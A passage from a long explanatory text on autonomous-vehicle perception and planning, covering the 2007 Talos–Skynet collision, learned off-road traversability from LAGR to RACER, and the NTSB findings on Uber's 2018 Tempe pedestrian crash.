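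Just as Talos pulled out to pass, a slight change in the laser readings made the path look open, and Skynet drove forward. Its software ignored Talos because Talos was outside the strip that represented the lane and did not yet obstruct Skynet's planned path. The planner had already stopped confining Skynet to the strip, but the software still used the strip to decide which other vehicles mattered.

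Skynet's sensors were also weak on that side. Its side-facing lasers scanned in a vertical plane and could not measure speed. The tracker registered Talos as moving only one second before the collision, when Talos came into view of the front bumper sensors. Skynet then had no room to swerve, with barriers on its right and Talos on its left.

### The collision from Talos's side

Talos should have been waiting in line behind the car that DARPA had assigned to follow Skynet. The road narrowed from two lanes to one before the junction, and a bug in Talos's map made the remaining lane about three metres too wide. The extra width let Talos drive past the DARPA car as if it were parked at the roadside.

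Talos's software tracked an object as moving only if its speed was above about three metres a second. The software marked the area ahead of a tracked object as forbidden, so Talos would give way. It treated slower objects as static obstacles and did not predict where they would go.

Talos stopped at the junction, checked for traffic from the left and found none. Skynet was standing in the intersection, and Talos's software represented it as a cluster of static objects. On an ordinary stretch of road, Talos would have kept several car lengths back from such a cluster in its lane, in case it was a queued vehicle. The engineers had switched this rule off inside intersections because they assumed static objects there would be signposts, traffic islands or overhanging trees.

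Talos's planner found a narrow path between Skynet and the left edge of the lane. To line up with the road beyond, Talos then had to turn right, close in front of Skynet. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that Talos would have got past if Skynet had stayed still. But Skynet moved off at about 1.5 metres a second, and Talos registered an object as a moving vehicle only above three metres a second. If Skynet had pulled away faster than that, Talos would have yielded, as it had half an hour earlier for Odin, Virginia Tech's robot.

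Talos's planner detected that its path was blocked 0.55 seconds before contact, when the car was travelling at about two metres a second and was roughly a metre from the point of collision. Its emergency plan was to brake as hard as possible while still steering along the last workable path, which turned towards Skynet. The planner also required the car to stay in its lane, although the road was one-way and had no oncoming traffic. Fletcher and colleagues recommend that in an emergency a planner should relax the lane constraint and prioritise avoiding the collision.

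It was not Talos's first contact of the day. About an hour and a half earlier, it had collided with Caroline, the robot of a team called CarOLO, for much the same reason. Caroline was creeping forward, so Talos's software treated it as a static object that kept turning up in a different place. Talos repeatedly planned a new path around it, then braked too late. (Urmson and colleagues count only one collision between vehicles in the race, but both of MIT's accounts describe two.)

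### Why Talos had no category for cars

With a threshold lower than three metres a second, Talos would have given way to more vehicles that did not exist. It estimated speed by comparing an object's outline from one scan to the next, 15 times a second. An object moving at 1.5 metres a second shifts by 10 centimetres between scans. But when Talos was moving, another 10 centimetres of a parked car's side could come into view between scans, changing the outline by the same amount. Similarly, when the lasers detected a wall through a gap, the visible patch slid across the wall as Talos drove along and looked like a car going the other way. Averaging over many scans reduced such errors but did not remove them.

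MIT had also tried recognising cars directly, which would have been another way to deal with slow ones. An early version of the software labelled anything about the size of a car as a car, which produced many false alarms on cluttered streets. Until June 2007, the team used a version based on size and distance from the lane. Then, during a test, sensor noise made the tracker briefly lose a waiting vehicle. When the tracker picked the vehicle up again, it assigned a new identification number, so the vehicle appeared to have just arrived and Talos went ahead out of turn.

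The team responded by dropping the vehicle category altogether. It reasoned that every classifier makes mistakes, and that the engineers who write the rest of the software tend to rely on the labels as if they were always right. This is a fair point about labels, but the incident was at least as much a failure of tracking. The software lost the order in which vehicles had arrived, which could have happened whatever their labels. Boss solved that problem without a classifier by using polygons around the stop lines, a method that would have worked equally well if it had used one.

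After the race, the researchers ran a vehicle detector on Talos's camera images. It found both Skynet and the car following it, but only in a fraction of the frames, and it also reported vehicles among the trees in the background. Fletcher and colleagues think that such a detector could have helped Talos keep its distance. But the software would also have needed to represent that Skynet was about to move, because Skynet, standing still in the junction, looked much like the parked cars that Talos had rightly driven past at the qualifying event.

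People make this judgement all the time. Earlier in the race, DARPA had paused Skynet in the wrong lane, and a driver employed by DARPA had to get past. There was enough room on the road, but he mounted the kerb to stay clear of Skynet's path. Other drivers on the course told DARPA that they missed being able to make eye contact with the robots, and had started watching the robots' front wheels for signs of what the vehicles would do.

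Boss's "observed moving" flag captures a little of this, since a car that stopped a few seconds ago is more likely to move than one that has stood still for an hour. But the flag works only if the tracker detected the earlier movement, which Talos could not do at low speeds. Skynet had a richer model that estimated how car-like each obstacle was, but it still drove into Talos because its path-planning code did not treat a car outside the lane as relevant.

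Fletcher and colleagues argue that, apart from the bug that widened the lane, the causes of the collision "reflected hard trade-offs" in perception and planning. The logs support this. MIT set its speed threshold high to avoid phantom vehicles, so it failed to track slow ones, while Cornell's tracker could follow slow objects but produced phantoms. A classifier would have made its own errors, and unstable labels still caused problems in 2018, when Uber's test vehicle lost an object's motion history each time the object's classification changed.

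### Richer models and the limits of a playbook

Boss won with a model made up of lanes, a grid of large obstacles and kerbs, a grid of hidden areas, and a list of rectangles with predicted motions. Urmson and colleagues considered this too little for driving at a human level and called for a richer representation with "more semantic information", meaning information about what things are. They gave the barrel as an example, because a car that recognised it would have no reason to wait for it to drive away.

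Urmson and colleagues knew of no formal method for proving that a vehicle would interact correctly even with a static environment, and they described verification of the part that builds the world model as "as of yet impossible". A mathematician can prove that a planning algorithm finds a path whenever the map contains one, but that proof holds even if the map marks a dust cloud as solid, so it doesn't show that the car will behave sensibly in dust.

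Instead, the team tested Boss, which drove more than 3,000 kilometres by itself during 16 months of development. Between February and October 2007, the team spent 65 days testing the complete system. They used a playbook of more than 250 driving situations, from an ordinary stop sign to a jammed intersection. Each entry described how Boss should behave, and the team reran the scenarios regularly to check that changes to one part of the software had not broken another.

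A playbook can contain only situations that somebody has thought of, and those situations can also combine. Even 250 scenarios form more than 31,000 pairs, and the dust incident required at least four conditions: a blocked road, a kerb, loose dirt beside the blind spot and a low branch. MIT's testing had a similar gap. The team had simulated Talos among vehicles that followed fixed paths, and had considered running copies of its software against each other, but decided there was not enough time. Leonard and colleagues write that such tests might have exposed the trouble with slow-moving robots before the race.

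Urmson and colleagues warned that it was too easy to "teach to the test" and produce a car that passes every test scenario but fails in a more varied world. To counter this, they held unscripted sessions in which other drivers interacted with Boss in normal traffic. They thought these sessions could make the car more robust but could "in no way guarantee that the system is correct", and they expected that their whole approach to testing would probably be insufficient for a vehicle sold to the public.

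## Off-road robots that learn what they can drive through

Boss's engineers tested the car on a written list of more than 250 driving situations. Nobody could write a comparable list for open country, where nearly everything in a vehicle's way is a plant, a stone or a slope, and no two are quite alike. A vehicle there also has to drive through some of the plants. Stanley avoided anything tall, which worked on a desert road with a clear strip down the middle, but a robot following that rule in a meadow could hardly move.

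### Why height is not enough

Stanley's height test could not tell tall grass from rocks. Any height threshold would treat a 40-centimetre clump of grass and a 40-centimetre rock the same way, even though they differ in stiffness. Sun, Rehg and Bobick write in *Learning for Ground Robot Navigation with Autonomous Data Collection* that "geometry does not directly encode traversability".

Most off-road robots of the 1990s and early 2000s built a three-dimensional map and applied hand-written rules to it. In *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation*, Jackel, Hackett and colleagues (2007) describe the result as "brittle, scripted behavior" and say the robots repeated the same errors. They cite a report for the National Academies that found off-road speed in complex terrain had only doubled in a decade.

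Classifying rough ground as either drivable or not is also too crude. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, point out that steep slopes, ditches, small rocks and many kinds of vegetation are all drivable to some degree. A robot that sorts them into two classes ends up too aggressive or too cautious. It needs to score each by how undesirable it is to cross, so that it can work out, for instance, how much dense brush to push through to avoid a small ditch. Engineers have tried deriving these scores from the robot's own driving experience, from deliberate collisions, and from the routes that people choose.

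### Learning from the robot's own passages

DARPA started its Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) programme in 2004. It gave each of eight teams two identical 100-kilogram robots with stereo cameras, satellite positioning, motion sensors and a bumper that registered impacts. The robots could not climb a rigid obstacle more than about 5 centimetres high, so they needed to tell rocks from compressible bushes.

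Every month the teams sent their software to DARPA, which ran it on a course about 100 metres long. DARPA changed the course each time so that nobody could tune a program to it. It also ran a baseline program from an earlier project and divided each team's speed by the baseline's. Jackel and colleagues report that all eight teams finished the first phase at between 1.2 and 2.2 times the baseline speed, above the required 1.1. The ratio allows comparison of results from courses of different difficulty, but it covers the whole system, including planning and long-range vision, so it does not show how much of the gain came from learning what was drivable.

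The robots' range also improved. According to Scientific American, most earlier robots could plan only about 25 feet ahead. By the end of the programme, Konolige, Agrawal and colleagues could typically give their robot a goal several hundred metres away and expect it to arrive (*Mapping, Navigation, and Learning for Off-Road Traversal*, 2009).

Sun and colleagues at Georgia Tech built one of the LAGR learning programs. It starts with a height test that rarely misses an obstacle but raises many false alarms, and it learns when to disregard that test. The program divides the ground into 20-centimetre squares. Each time the cameras view a square, the program reduces that patch of the image to 13 numbers, eight for the directions of edges and five for the heights of points. It then groups similar patches into clusters, which have no names such as "grass". Fewer than 1,000 clusters were enough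 even in complicated natural surroundings.

When the robot drives across a square, the program looks up every earlier view of it and adds one to the count for that cluster at that distance. If the bumper or the motors show that something has stopped the robot, the program halves those counts instead.

To judge a new square, the program applies the height test to each view of it, giving closer views more weight. It ignores the result for any view whose cluster has turned up often enough on ground the robot has crossed. For example, suppose the robot has viewed a sapling from three distances, with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and the height test has labeled it an obstacle each time. The obstacle score is 6 out of 6. Once the robot has driven over several similar saplings, the two closer views are familiar and their results no longer count, so the score falls to 1 out of 6.

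Stanley's colour model took its training examples from the laser map, so it could extend the height test but not correct it. The Georgia Tech program uses examples from the wheels and bumper instead, so it can learn that the height test is wrong about a particular kind of object.

It did so in both of the team's tests. On a parking deck, the stereo cameras measured the painted lines as more than 50 centimetres high. The error was constant, so averaging over time could not remove it, but driving across the paint did. The three bins on the deck stayed on the map as obstacles, although the robot never hit one. In a forest glade, the robot drove over several saplings, and the program then stopped marking similar saplings as obstacles but still marked the large trees.

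No engineer had listed saplings as drivable, so this was a novel affordance, although a modest one. A person was steering in the forest, so the program did not have to decide whether to try the first sapling. Sun and colleagues published maps from the two sites but no error rates, which makes it hard to say how often the program would be wrong elsewhere.

### Learning by running into things

A robot that collides with things on purpose can collect examples of failure as well as success. In *The learning and use of traversability affordance using range images*, Uğur, Doğar and colleagues did this in simulation, where collisions do no damage. Their robot was about the size of a large suitcase and carried a laser scanner. In each trial, the program scanned a scene containing ten balls, boxes and cylinders, drove the robot in one of seven directions, and recorded whether it covered the expected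 distance. If a ball rolled out of the way, the trial counted as a success because the robot kept moving.

The program cut the scan into 900 patches and described each by its distances and the angles of its surfaces, which gave 35,100 numbers in all. For each direction of travel, it then picked the 100 to 400 numbers that best separated successes from failures, without ever learning to recognise a ball or a box. Vertical shape was more informative than horizontal shape, which makes sense because an upright cylinder and a ball are both round from side to side, but only the ball curves from top to bottom.

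The team ran 3,000 trials for each direction, using 2,000 for learning and 1,000 for testing. The predictions were right in 93.0% to 95.1% of the test trials. In a virtual room with 40 objects, the robot drove towards balls and rolled them aside. It mostly steered around boxes. The same program then worked on the real robot without further training, in trials that included waste bins and computer cases.

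Cylinders lying on their sides were the most useful objects for training. A lying cylinder gives examples of both outcomes, because it rolls away when the robot meets it side-on and blocks the way when the robot meets it end-on. Its curved side also resembles the surface of a ball, and its flat ends resemble the faces of a box. A program trained only on lying cylinders was right at least 83.8% of the time about each of the other shapes.

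The program predicts only whether the robot will keep moving, not where the ball will go. A ball may roll into something fragile or jam against a wall. Describing a later version of the experiment, Ugur and Şahin note that a box hidden behind a cylinder lying on its side can stop the cylinder from rolling, and the scanner cannot detect the box.

Deciding whether to move an obstacle therefore takes a further step, which roboticists study as "navigation among movable obstacles". The planner has to compare trying to move the obstacle with going round it. Suppose a log lies across a track and the planner scores time and wear in points, where lower is better. Pushing the log adds 15 points, driving the track beyond it adds 20, and a detour adds 60. If the push fails, the robot must still take the detour. With a 70% chance that the log will move, trying adds 15 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 47 points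 on average, so the robot should push. With a 30% chance, the average is 63, so it should take the detour at once. The two options are equal at 37.5%.

### Learning prices from human routes

Crusher was an off-road vehicle that Carnegie Mellon researchers developed in the 2000s to cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. Its first cost maps, which scored how undesirable each patch of ground was to drive over, came from a hand-written formula. The formula calculated each score from dozens of measurements supplied by the perception software, such as the height of the tallest object and how densely laser returns filled the space at wheel height. Over more than three years, engineers made 145 changes to the formula's structure and more than 300 to its parameters, which Silver and colleagues estimate took hundreds of hours.

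People can drive well over rough ground but struggle to say how heavily a route planner should penalize each kind of terrain. Silver and colleagues therefore had people drive the vehicle and searched for penalties that would give each human route the lowest total penalty of any available route. Their program repeatedly plans a route using the current penalties and compares it with the human one. It then raises the penalty for terrain that is more common on the planned route and lowers it for terrain that is more common on the human route.

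In one round of a simplified version, the current penalties are 3 per metre for grass and 1 for bare ground, and a person drives through 20 metres of grass instead of taking a 50-metre detour over bare ground. The planner picks the detour because its total penalty is 50, against 60 for the grass. The program then raises the penalty for bare ground by 0.01 for each metre of detour, to 1.5, and lowers the penalty for grass by 0.01 for each metre of grass, to 2.8. The grass route now totals 56 and the detour 75, so the planner picks the driver's route. The full method also requires the human route to win by a margin, which is larger for alternatives that differ more from it. This rules out the useless solution in which every penalty is zero and all routes tie.

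The team first used the method on satellite and aerial data. In one timed comparison, a person took 12 minutes to draw example routes, but an hour to classify the terrain and set penalties by hand. The learned map also matched a separate set of human routes better than the hand-made map did, with an error of 0.43 versus 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Crusher drove more than 600 kilometres in monitored tests using learned maps of this kind.

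For Crusher's own sensors, a version learned from about 3 kilometres of human driving replaced the hand-written formula. Silver and colleagues compared the hand-tuned formula with three learned versions over more than 150 kilometres, divided into 295 short trials for each. Crusher averaged 3.24 metres a second with the hand-tuned formula and needed 0.027 emergency safety stops per trial. With the best learned version, it averaged 3.39 metres a second and 0.030 stops, a difference in stops that could easily be chance.

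Another learned version needed 0.054 stops per trial, twice as many as the hand-tuned one. The team had fitted its terrain penalties using a planner that ignored the vehicle's limited ability to turn. Such a planner can route the vehicle around an obstacle with little added penalty, so a low penalty for the obstacle was enough to reproduce the human route. Crusher's actual steering planner needed a higher penalty to make the vehicle turn in time. An engineer would have had trouble noticing this by inspecting the learned penalties alone, because they were wrong only in combination with a different planner.

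### Twenty metres of grass

Once the planner has assigned penalties to terrain and possible damage, it can decide whether to drive through something by comparing totals. Suppose a vehicle can cross 20 metres of tall grass, at a penalty of 2 per metre, or take a 60-metre detour over bare ground, at a penalty of 1 per metre. The grass totals 40 and the detour 60. But the grass may hide a rock that would damage the vehicle, which carries a penalty of 500. If the chance of a rock is 2%, the expected penalty for the grass is 40 + 0.02 × 500 = 50, and the vehicle drives through. Above 4%, the grass has a higher expected penalty than the detour (65 at a 5% chance, for example), and the vehicle goes round.

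The other numbers in the sum are fairly easy to defend. Engineers can measure the length of the detour and estimate a repair bill. The chance of a rock has to come from the robot's experience, and the plant in front of it may be one it has never met. (Road cars face the same sum with debris, at a far higher price for being wrong.)

At these probabilities, a robot needs many crossings to learn how risky grass is. If 5% of grass patches hide a rock, a robot still has a 36% chance of crossing 20 of them without hitting one. The chance of a clean run doesn't fall below 5% until 59 crossings. Even then, the evidence would apply only to the same kind of grass in places where rocks are equally common.

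A robot that learns during normal driving avoids what looks dangerous, so nearly all its examples are of safe ground. Silver and colleagues point out that such a robot must drive into an obstacle to learn that it is one, and may then be unable to tell which patch of ground caused the problem. Sun and colleagues designed their program around this shortage of unsafe examples, so it models only what safe ground looks like. They acknowledge that this assumes no obstacle looks safe from most viewpoints, which is false for a rock hidden in grass.

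Ugur and Şahin trained their program only on balls, which always roll aside, and it then predicted that the robot could drive through everything. Nothing in the training data had ever stopped the robot, so the program had no way to learn what a barrier looks like. It was right in only 30% of trials with boxes and 34% of trials with upright cylinders, the two kinds of object that do not move. When it was right, the object presumably stood outside the robot's path.

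Human routes help because a driver who steers around a boulder provides evidence that it is an obstacle without hitting it. Crusher's 3 kilometres of driving yielded millions of examples of ground that people had avoided. But the evidence is ambiguous, since a driver may stay off a meadow because it is boggy or because the track leads where she is going. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) uses 1,130 kilometres of recorded drives and treats ground that nobody drove on as unlabelled rather than bad. This avoids teaching the model that drivable meadows are impassable, but it leaves the model with no confirmed examples of ground that would stop a vehicle.

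### RACER and the move to higher speed

LAGR's small robots could safely bump into a bush and back off. DARPA's next large off-road programme, Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), ran from 2021 and used two-ton all-terrain vehicles at speeds where a collision could end the test. In the first experiment, at Fort Irwin, California, in spring 2022, teams made more than 40 runs of about 2 miles each and reached just under 20 miles an hour. DARPA's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022) divides the rocks, bushes and ditches there into hazards that could severely damage the vehicle and impediments that could do little harm. It describes identifying and avoiding obstacles at speed as the hardest part.

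The vehicles then drove faster and farther. In March 2023, vehicles with nobody on board covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, averaging 10 miles an hour and peaking at about 25, according to DARPA's *RACER's Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Navigate Third Test* (2023).

The fourth experiment, in Texas in late 2023, was a better test of unfamiliar ground because the teams had never operated there, had no sensor data from the area and got no practice before the official courses. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports more than 30 runs and 150 miles through trees, bushes, ditches and creek crossings, at up to 30 miles an hour. The teams could adapt their software during the experiment, so it was not entirely new to the terrain on later runs.

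These distances are impressive, but DARPA's announcements don't give the number of times a person had to intervene. In its 2023 announcement, DARPA said only that interventions fell as speed rose. Without a count, nobody outside the programme can tell how often the vehicles misjudged a bush.

RACER also added a 12-ton tracked vehicle, which can flatten shrubs that would stop a two-ton one. A terrain penalty learned on one vehicle may therefore be wrong for the other. *DGT-Map* (2026) builds this difference into the map by learning a penalty between 0 and 1 for each combination of place, direction of travel and vehicle. Direction matters because a vehicle that can drive straight down a bank may roll over if it drives along the side.

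### Learning from hindsight and from other people's pictures

A fast-moving vehicle has to judge distant ground from only a few laser points. Once it has driven closer, its software has a much better map of the same ground, built from later measurements. Researchers use that map to label the earlier, poorer view as a training example. *RoadRunner* (2024) uses this method, with data from the RACER software of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to train a model to predict the ground's height and traversability directly from cameras and lidar.

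Newer systems also use vision foundation models, which are large image models already trained on vast collections of pictures. These models turn each part of an image into a list of numbers, and things that look alike to people tend to get similar lists. A robot can therefore detect that a shrub it has never driven near resembles shrubs it has encountered before.

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas. Its model trains on about four hours of human driving, without hand-labelled images. It learns to fill in parts of the map that the sensors have not yet covered, using hindsight maps as the answers. It uses human routes and a descendant of the Crusher method to learn how strongly to avoid each patch of ground. To learn safe speeds, it also assigns a target speed of zero to a small sample of ground where the driver did not go, a guess that will sometimes be wrong.

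The team tested four versions on an all-terrain vehicle over a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometres with vegetation and man-made obstacles. An operator intervened when a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress.

| Version | Interventions | Of which collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prices, no filling-in of the map | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |
| Filled-in map, hand-designed price formula | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
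| Filled-in map, learned prices | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Filled-in map, learned prices, allowance for risk | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |

Triest and colleagues report that the last version made 80% fewer navigation errors. That figure seems to add collisions to interventions, which already included every collision. Interventions alone fell from four to one, or 75%. With counts this small, one more intervention could change how the versions rank. The hand-designed formula, with its parameters tuned on human routes, was the fastest version and needed no more interventions than the best learned one.

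A vehicle can also get into trouble by choosing the wrong direction beyond the edge of its map. Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments*, used satellite images to extend a vehicle's recorded experience to ground it had not visited. They planned many routes across this larger area and used them to train a camera model to pick out promising directions. In tests over five courses totalling about 1.5 kilometres, this reduced human interventions. The test rules required intervention at dead ends as well as at dangerous ground, so the reduction is weak evidence of how well the vehicle judged single objects.

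### Allowing for what the model does not know

When a learned map gives a patch of ground a single difficulty score, it doesn't show how much evidence supports that score. *ProTrav* (2026) notes that recent learned methods generally produce a single value, and it instead carries uncertainty about the height of the ground through to the traversability estimate. TravSUITE's model predicts a distribution of possible difficulty scores for each cell, and the planner can then use the average of the worst ones, a measure called conditional value at risk.

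Suppose the planner averages over only the worst 20% of outcomes for the patch of grass. With a 2% chance of a rock, the rock accounts for a tenth of those outcomes, so crossing the grass comes to 40 + 0.1 × 500 = 90 points and the vehicle takes the 60-point detour. It now switches to the detour when the chance of a rock exceeds 0.8%, instead of 4%. The vehicle will avoid more rocks but also go round a lot of harmless grass, which fits the drop in average speed from 4.79 to 4.49 metres a second in the snow.

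In one test, the vehicle met a group of traffic cones on the trail. The training drives had contained no cones, and the version that used average penalties planned a path straight through them. The predictions for the cones varied widely, so averaging over the worst outcomes raised their penalty enough for the vehicle to swerve into the grass, although its software had no information about what cones mean.

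The result is encouraging, but it depended on the model predicting a wide range of outcomes for something new. Models can also make confident but wrong predictions about unfamiliar things, and then the worst predicted outcomes are close to the average. A rock completely hidden by grass is even harder to handle, because the image shows only ordinary grass. The model can account for the rock only if its training data included rocks in similar grass.

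Slowing down helps even when the estimated probability is badly wrong. At half the speed, a vehicle hits a rock with a quarter of the energy. Suppose this reduces the penalty for hitting the rock from 500 to 125, while the slower crossing adds 10 to the penalty for the grass. At a 5% chance of a rock, the total is 50 + 0.05 × 125, or about 56, so the planner again chooses the grass over the detour. The probability at which it switches to the detour rises from 4% to 8%, so it can tolerate a larger error in its estimate. Sun and colleagues relied on the same principle when they let their robot approach doubtful ground cautiously and use its bumper to check for obstacles. Touch is a good test for a sapling or a rock, but a poor one for a ditch or a bog, where the robot may be stuck before it detects the hazard.

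A cautious planner cannot make up for objects that perception misses. Ugur and Şahin gave their robot a careful mode in which it moved only if the program predicted that at least two neighbouring directions were clear. In a real room, the robot rolled a cylinder aside and avoided a gap that was too narrow, but it still ran into parts of a table and a chair that were much thinner than anything in its training.

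TravSUITE automatically adjusts its caution to the vehicle's speed. Above a set speed, it gives more weight to the worst outcomes, and below a second, lower speed it gives them less, so a vehicle making little progress will accept more risk. Boss and Talos loosened their constraints when stuck for the same reason. The drawback in all three is that the software takes more risk where it has found no safe way forward.

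DARPA's *RACER's Finish Line* (2026) likewise compares the programme's perception software to a driver who slows down on seeing cones and a badly parked car, but it gives no measurements of how well this works. It also reports that retraining for a new environment now takes a day instead of weeks. Fast retraining is plainly useful to soldiers, who used the vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in a live exercise in November 2025. But each retraining can change how passable the software rates every plant on the map, so a vehicle that went round a thicket in last week's tests may drive through it today.

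## Two pedestrian collisions: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

A car in a city has to predict what people will do without touching them, whereas an off-road robot can nudge a bush to find out whether it gives way. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking across the road. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a woman whom another car had thrown into its lane and dragged her about 6 metres.

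Pedestrians are familiar objects in a city, and each car detected the woman it hit before the collision. But engineers had written rules that depended on the software classifying her correctly, in Uber's Tempe crash, or locating her correctly, in Cruise's San Francisco crash. In both cases the perception software made an error, and the rules then produced a dangerous plan.

### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

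Uber's car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with the company's own sensors and driving software. At 9:58 p.m. it was travelling at about 45 miles an hour in the right-hand lane of North Mill Avenue, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median on the left, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

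| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
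| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, which left plenty of room to stop. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it placed her in the car's path only once she had begun to enter its lane.

### How each label carried its own path

The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, the label determined the object's goal, meaning where an object of that type would normally head. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to follow that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict its path. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the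 software treated it as stationary and disregarded it unless it was already in the car's way.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It treated the woman as a new object with no measured speed, so it at first predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label lasted, the software used the goal to predict that she would travel along the lane she was in, parallel to the car. Neither prediction included her movement across the road.

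A straight line through two of her earlier positions, with no label, would have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the median kerb. After 1.7 seconds, with 3.9 seconds left before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 metres from the kerb by the NTSB's measurements of the road. She was therefore walking briskly, at about 1.8 metres a second. At that pace she would cover another 7 metres before impact and end up 13 metres from the kerb, and the car's lane ran from about 10 to 14 metres. Real sensor readings are noisier than these figures, so the software would probably have needed a little longer to be sure.

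(Talos made a similar error in 2007, when it steered past the slow-moving Skynet as if it were a fixed obstacle.)

Even when Uber's software correctly labelled someone a pedestrian, it assigned them the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it assigned no goal, though it might still predict a crossing from the person's measured velocity if it kept the pedestrian label throughout. The NTSB writes that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

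This omission is hard to excuse because Uber had good reason to expect such cases. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber also trained its operators for such encounters, using motorised dummies on a closed course.

### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of what it classified as a stationary object. Three-tenths of a second later, the pedestrian was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. The software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

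Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in an emergency because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no danger. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the danger remained after a second, the car would brake up to its limits only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The car sounded the alert and began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact, and hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

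Removing the pause would have helped only to a limited extent, because the brakes could not have reached the software's maximum deceleration in time. At the permitted build-up rate of 5 metres per second cubed, that took 1.4 seconds, and the car had 1.2 seconds left. A rough calculation suggests that braking at once under those limits would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 miles an hour. With a build-up rate four times as fast, which Uber adopted after the crash, it would have been between 20 and 25.

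The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber turned it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course, the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

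### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone, on which she was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the phone 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and her eyes were off the road from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

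The NTSB also blamed Uber's safety culture. The self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of testing on public roads. In late 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the about ten months before the crash, so it had reason to expect inattention.

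Research cited by the NTSB has found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber's emergency design depended on this kind of monitoring, because the software held back the brakes so that the operator could act. Yet the company did little to make sure she was watching the road.

The other factors the agency listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there, which it thought drugs might have influenced.

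### Better labels or a more careful plan

A better classifier might have saved her, since a steady "pedestrian" label would have let the software use her velocity to predict the crossing. But the software would have had to choose that label early and keep it, at night, for a person walking beside a bicycle, because a single change of label would have made it discard her earlier positions.

Keeping those positions was a more dependable remedy, because it would have worked even while the labels were wrong. The car could also have slowed down while the label kept changing. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, starting 3.9 seconds before impact, would have brought it to the woman's path about a second later and at half the speed. She would have walked well over a metre further by then, which might have been enough for the car to miss her. A car that braked this way would also slow down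 for harmless objects with unstable labels, but that would be a much smaller nuisance than the violent false braking that Uber was trying to avoid.

Uber revised the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The software no longer suppressed braking, and it would brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on, put two people back in each car, added a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away, and set up a separate safety department.

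When Uber ran the crash data through software from September 2018, the program labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked more than 4 seconds before. According to Uber, this would have avoided the collision. The new version combined the changes to prediction and braking with other improvements, so the simulation can't show whether better labels alone would have prevented the crash.

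Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash. The company resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. The NTSB can recommend rules but cannot impose them. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require developers to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, and to evaluate the assessments. It also asked Arizona to require anyone testing there to apply first, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators.

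### A person thrown into the lane

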